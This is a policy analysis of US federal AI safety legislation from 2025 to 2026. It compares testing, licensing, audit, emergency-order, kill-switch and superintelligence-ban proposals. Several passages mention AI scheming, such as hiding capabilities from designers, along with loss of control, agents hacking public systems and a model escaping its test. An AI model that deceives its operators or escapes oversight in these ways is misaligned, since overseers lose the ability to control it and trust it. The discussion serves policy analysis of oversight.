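Hawley and Blumenthal were worried about much more than the biological and nuclear threats that concerned Cruz. Their proposed tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Such incidents include loss of control, an adversary using the model as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. They also include "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding what it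 can do.

The bill's definition of loss of control is very broad. It includes any behavior that goes against a system's instructions or beyond the scope its operators intended. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French would meet the definition. This does little harm in the bill as written, because the definition only guides the tests. Developers would not have to report such incidents, and the Energy Department could not ban a model because of one. If Congress later used the same definition as a ground for blocking models, officials could justify blocking almost any model.

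The bill would require the energy secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards for certification and licensing, within 360 days of enactment. The program would also develop options, including "potential nationalization", for managing or preventing superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in most fields and could evade human control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

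### The push for a vote in September 2026

The 2025 bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee and was still waiting for a vote almost a year later. On 15 September 2026, the day after Rozen described the auditors and the proof request, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders to ask for a vote. The article links to the text introduced in 2025, so the senators were trying to revive their old bill. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the same day, also described Hawley's bill as already introduced.

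The letter cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into public websites and systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the two senators wrote. This argument supports their bill better than it would support one about biological and nuclear weapons, because their bill would have the Energy Department test specifically for loss of control.

They were also asking Thune to make time for a rival to the bill he was negotiating. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before the elections, according to Solender. Stanciuc quotes Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, who listed Congress's other unfinished business and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

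### Permission before release and intervention afterwards

These proposals differ most in what happens when officials do nothing. If the developer needs permission, the model stays off the market, but if the government has to intervene to stop a model, the developer can release it. American law uses both approaches. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and regulators can order a recall if they find a defect.

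Suppose developers want to release 20 covered models a year, one of them is dangerous, and government testers have time to examine 8 properly. If every model needs permission, the dangerous one cannot be released untested, but 12 models are still waiting at the end of the first year and 24 at the end of the second, which is three years' work. If models can be released unless the government intervenes, 12 a year are released unexamined. Officials choosing models at random would miss the dangerous one 60% of the time, though they would do better if they had some idea which models to worry about.

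A real licensing office would probably shorten its tests rather than let the queue grow like that. Approval would then mean very little, and the public might trust a model more than the tests justified.

The argument for requiring permission is that some harm cannot be undone, so the developer should have to make its case before anyone can copy the weights or save a pathogen design. Licensing also forces small or secretive developers to come forward, since releasing a model without a license is a violation even if officials didn't know about the model.

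But licensing also delays harmless models, and small firms are least able to withstand the delay. It would also give an administration an easy way to hurt a company it disliked. The administration could leave the company's application unanswered, which would avoid issuing an order with reasons for a judge to examine. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes that risk hard to dismiss.

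The Romney bill partly avoided both problems. It required developers to give notice and submit evidence, but to stop a model, the under secretary had to act and explain the decision. With an explicit waiting period, it would have worked much like merger review. That seems a better starting point than requiring a license for every release, as long as the office had enough staff to use its 90 days and could reopen a case later.

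### Where the draft stands

As Rozen describes it, the draft relies on government intervention. Nobody has reported that it includes a license requirement, a duty to give notice or a waiting period. The details could still make it a licensing system in effect, if the secretary requested proof before every release and developers had to wait for a favorable answer.

Like the Romney bill, the draft would let the government stop a release, and like the 2025 bill, it would use government testers. Neither earlier bill included the draft's duty of care. Under Romney's bill, agencies would have written specific standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Developers would have known more precisely what the government expected, but the agencies would have had to keep rewriting the standards as models changed.

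The draft goes well beyond Thune and Klobuchar's earlier bill. In 2023 they proposed that companies deploying "critical-impact" AI assess its risks and send transparency reports to the Commerce Department, according to Akin Gump's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation and Accountability Act* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, recommended extending that bill to advanced general-purpose systems and letting the commerce secretary keep a system from the public if it posed an unacceptable risk. The draft would do roughly what the institute recommended, although someone other than the secretary may hold the blocking power.

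The table compares the draft with the three earlier plans.

| | 2023 framework | 2024 Romney bill | 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Over 10^26 operations, with limits on purpose | Over 10^26 operations | The most advanced; exact test unknown |
| What the developer submits | Registration details and incident reports | Its own test results, and more on request | Code, data and weights on request | Proof of reasonable steps on request; contents unknown |
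| Who decides | Independent oversight body | Commerce under secretary | Energy tests, but nobody rules on safety | Commerce secretary judges the proof; who blocks is unknown |
| Does release wait for approval? | Company needs a license; unclear for each model | No approval needed; any waiting period left to regulations | No, but the developer must participate in testing | No license reported; waiting period unknown |
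| Court review | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes; procedure unknown |
| Penalties | Not specified | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | At least $1 million a day | Unknown |
| Outcome | Not enacted | Lapsed in January 2025 | No vote by mid-September 2026 | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |

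## Rival federal proposals since July 2026

While Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar kept their text private, House members published bills with many of the same powers. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with Lori Trahan in July. It relies mainly on reports and private audits, but it would also let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop using a model. Critics of Anthropic's October proposal called the FRONTIER Act the stronger bill.

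### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported. The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting feedback and narrowed the override, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases, a site that collects statements from Congress.

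The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of the routine work. The commerce secretary would appoint this official, whereas the Romney bill required Senate confirmation.

Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the under secretary about critical safety incidents. Larger developers would also need a public safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The top tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. They would have to hire a private assessor that the under secretary licenses.

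The assessor would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which goes further than Illinois's audits, which check only compliance. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so officials would not have to rely on the developer's version. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the assessor would then have 7 days to say whether the proposed fixes are enough.

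Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor that learned its earlier approval was no longer valid would have to report this within seven days. The Senate draft, as reported, has no such duty. The under secretary could also require an extra assessment at any time, which is the act's closest equivalent to the draft's request for proof of safety. A private firm hired by the developer would carry out the assessment, whereas the draft would let the commerce secretary send government auditors.

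That firm might go easy on its client. The under secretary would have to revoke the firm's license if models it had approved turned out to be badly protected, unless the firm had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Victims of a disaster would have much less leverage over the firm, because they could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

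The assessor's standard is also weaker than it looks. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings its users $40 billion in benefits a year and has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. If a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve that chance, the developer would have to buy it under Learned Hand's test, because it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm a year, but not under the act's standard, because the model's benefits already outweigh its risk. The under secretary could demand more through regulations, but a duty of care like the one in the Senate draft would probably be stricter on this point.

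The act is stronger than California's SB 53 on loss of control because a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a "cyber weapon", which would cover a criminal who directs a model step by step.

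### Emergency orders from the commerce secretary

Under section 8, the secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. It could also be narrow, for example by closing a model's biology functions to unvetted users. It would normally also apply to retrained versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one.

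The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The secretary would therefore have to find that the risk exists or soon will. That is much easier than showing that the harm is near, which the word "imminent" seems to require. A model that gives real help with a pathogen creates the risk as soon as people can use it, even if an attacker would need a year to finish the work.

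For the hypothetical model whose filters failed in 4 of 50 attempts, the secretary would first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. A secretary not satisfied with the repair could then issue a provisional order, say on 20 May. The developer would have until 30 May to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would expire by 4 July at the latest. Before then, the secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, and could renew that order after making a new finding.

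The secretary could keep the model off the market for 135 days, until 2 October, without any renewal. Until the final order was issued, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The secretary would have to prove at the hearing that "adequate evidence supports the order", but could choose the hearing officer. A court could set aside the final order only under the deferential "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which in practice puts the burden on the developer.

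Under this order-first design, a provisional order expires unless the secretary decides to continue it. This protects developers less than a rule under which an order lapses unless a judge upholds it. However, the secretary cannot reissue the same provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

The secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order, and the hearing provision makes no exception for classified evidence. That would be fairer to the developer than what courts required in *Ralls*, but the secretary might have to leave the best evidence about a nuclear or biological threat out of the decision. The secretary also needs a technical assessment before making a final finding only if the department has published methods for one. A secretary could therefore skip the assessment by never publishing any methods, which creates an incentive not to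 publish them.

If a developer disobeyed, the act would require a court to order compliance without asking whether the harm was irreparable, so the government would not have to meet the *Winter* test. Fines could reach $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce's export letter was unenforceable. But officials could have replied that they were acting for another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign military intelligence, which the letter mentioned.

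### From an override to a floor

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws based on the type of rule they impose. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The Senate draft would instead stop states from enforcing their laws on certain risks. This could block a wider range of rules, but only for those risks.

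States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could choose to receive developers' reports and sue for fines of up to $1 million a day.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Other groups were more positive. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that promotes outside audits of AI developers, called the act "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases, but still asked for improvements. AVERI was likely to prefer a bill built around audits, though Purser had criticized the June version. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state" patchwork in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

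On 19 November Trahan released a revision that would add corrective orders, a new Commerce office and a federal floor. A corrective order would be a step between a critical report and an emergency suspension, since most faults in a model's safeguards call for a repair. The floor would set minimum requirements, so Illinois could keep its audits and New York its 72-hour deadline. It would also deny Republicans such as Cruz what they most wanted from a federal law, though Trahan will need fewer Republican votes in the House once Democrats take control of it in January.

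### Anthropic's October proposal

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths…* (2026). The risk would have to come from particular dangers, such as the creation or release of a biological weapon.

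Anthropic's proposal requires only a risk of the deaths, although that headline can easily be misread to mean they must already have happened. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures. The proposal's compute threshold, the 10^25 operations that Rijo described, is lower than the FRONTIER Act's, which makes the proposal broader in that respect.

The proposal is much weaker when officials want to stop a model. They would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the secretary could issue an order first and defend it later. Under Anthropic's rule, the model with the faulty filters would probably go on sale unless officials persuaded a judge in time. The government's scientists would also have to defend their predictions against the developer's experts, who know the model better.

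If a judge read "imminent" to mean that harm is about to happen, evidence that a model could help design a pathogen might not be enough, because the attacker would still have months of laboratory work to do. By the time an attack was clearly coming, blocking the model would achieve little. The FRONTIER Act's definition largely avoids this problem because its test is whether the risk is present.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the proposal "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The first claim seems right, but the second depends on whether officials would lose the power they used in June. Tom's Hardware reported that the proposal would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, and Commerce would first have to win in court.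 In June, Commerce needed only a letter, though that letter relied on a doubtful reading of export law. The FRONTIER Act would also take away other agencies' powers over imminent catastrophic risks, but would give the secretary a fast and clearly legal replacement.

Critics also disliked the treatment of evaluators. An independent third party would periodically assess each developer and its models. It would have to register with Commerce but would not need a license, and the developer could pay it as long as the payment did not affect its independence. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers pay their auditors, but under that act Commerce could revoke the license of an assessor that approved bad safeguards. Registration alone gives officials no comparable penalty. A respectable argument against licensing is that an administration hostile to one developer could refuse to license the evaluators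 that developer trusts, or license only friendly ones.

After the June shutdown, Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved. Hashim wrote that the company's business interests appeared to have outweighed its safety concerns. Both explanations could be true, since a rule that protects a developer from political pressure also protects it when officials are right.

Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic was on the defensive. A spokesperson replied that the bill represented the proposals in the company's *Advanced AI Framework*, which it had campaigned for since June, and called them "sensible policies". This is accurate but incomplete, because the framework offered Congress several options and the October text, as reported, follows the one that restrains the government most.

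The proposal would also override some state laws. According to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company made no similar promise about the court requirement.

The table compares the proposal with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July and with the Senate draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal | The draft, as reported |
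|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks safety | Private auditors; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Private evaluators, registered but unlicensed | Commerce secretary and government auditors |
| Who stops a model | Commerce secretary | A court, at the government's request | The US government; exact body unknown |
| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | A model the government judges unsafe |
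| Burden of proof | Secretary at the hearing; developer in court | Government | Unknown |
| State law | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | Overrides some laws; wording due for revision | No state enforcement on certain risks |

Like Anthropic's proposal, the draft involves the federal courts, and like both other proposals, it uses the Commerce Department. Its reported trigger is the loosest of the three because, unless the unpublished text defines "unsafe", a secretary could call a model unsafe without showing that anything catastrophic was present or near.

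### Bills that require an off switch

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown, slowdown or suspension.

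The department would act in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Commerce would therefore advise on the decision but not make it. The power would apply in "certain emergency situations", including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents count.

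Regulations would therefore set most of the conditions for an order. The department would define an emergency, decide that one had begun and issue the order. This is fast and lets experts update the rules, but a developer could not tell from the statute what would get its model shut down. The Senate draft, as reported, has the same weakness because it does not define "unsafe" models.

A developer without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. For a developer earning $50 million a day, the larger fine would equal two-fifths of its daily revenue, so it would be a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's $1 million maximum.

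How much an off switch would help depends on where the model is running. Anthropic turned off Fable and Mythos worldwide within hours in June, which suggests that developers can already shut down a model that customers reach through the company's own servers. They cannot shut down copies running elsewhere from downloaded weights. In a case like the July break-in, the model is on the company's computers, but people may not notice that it has escaped from its test. A switch helps there only if someone is watching the model closely enough to use it, so monitoring is at least as important as the switch.

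Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that escapes human control. The Senate draft does not clearly fill this gap. Its duty of care might require an off switch as a reasonable step, but the developer and the secretary could disagree about that.

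Congress would have to reconcile this bill with the FRONTIER Act before passing both. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would invalidate any shutdown order that another department issued because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law authorizing the order expressly referred to that section. The sponsors would have to choose between Commerce and Homeland Security or write a rule for dividing the work between them.

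Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a bill on 16 September that would also require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, according to Stanciuc. At that time, the senators in the bipartisan talks still hoped for a markup. Kennedy's requirement is compatible with a power to block unsafe models, because a shutdown mechanism makes it possible to carry out a blocking order after release. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, doubted that Congress would pass anything before an emergency, saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

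### Testing and access before release

The shutdown bills mostly deal with models that have already gone wrong, while other proposals would let officials examine models earlier. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Jacobs's office presented it as a broad safety bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported that government evaluators would test models before developers deployed them to customers or inside the company. Auditors under the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft would do similar work, though possibly not on models that never leave the company.

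Democrats also proposed an AI Safety Board that would have access to models for 45 days before release, compared with 30 days under the voluntary review in Trump's June order. The extra time would help when testers have to repeat their work after a developer changes its filters.

It would also require a lot of staff. If five developers each released a new model every two months, and each review took 45 days, the board would have almost four models to test at any time. CAISI's 30 employees would have to split into teams of about eight, with nobody left to run the agency. The Senate draft avoids this permanent workload by letting the secretary choose when to send auditors, but a dangerous model might be released before anyone asked to see it.

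Cantwell's October framework also calls for federal testing, but for a much wider range of risks than Cruz named. She has said she objects to preemption because the federal standard might be too weak, so some agreement on overriding state laws might still be possible if the federal law is strong. If she chairs the Commerce Committee from January, the testing provisions in the Senate draft have a better chance of surviving than most of its other provisions.

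None of this settles how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger protection. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), published in November, proposes a common scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each, and publish them within six months.

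This approach is based on how the government classifies laboratories that handle germs. A laboratory working with a harmless strain of bacteria needs little more than clean benches and trained staff, while one working with Ebola needs sealed rooms and protective suits. Under a similar system for AI, a model that could give expert help with a pathogen might have to stay on highly secure servers and answer biology questions only for vetted users. Officials would then have a more precise standard than "unsafe", and developers could find out before release what they had to do. But unlike Ebola, which stays about as dangerous from year to year, a model can move up a level after some retraining or after a user finds a better way to prompt it, so officials would need to reclassify models constantly.

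The framework would also place examiners inside companies, as federal regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who worked there every day could see a test go wrong as it happened, unlike auditors who arrived just before release. The Senate draft's auditors could work this way, but only if Congress paid for many more of them. According to the framework, legal protections for makers of military equipment can also shield AI companies when their models fail. It would remove that shield for risks the companies should have anticipated. No account of the Senate draft mentions military uses.

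### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with the "precursor" traits it lists. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to the magazine Reason, which argued that the ban would make some of today's AI illegal.

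Under such a ban, building the system would itself be the offense, so a developer could not defend its model by showing that it had taken reasonable steps. The Senate draft is almost the opposite, since it rests on the premise that companies will keep building more capable models and should do so carefully. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Officials enforcing even that ban would need inspection powers much like those in the draft, because they would have to know what developers were doing with their internal models.
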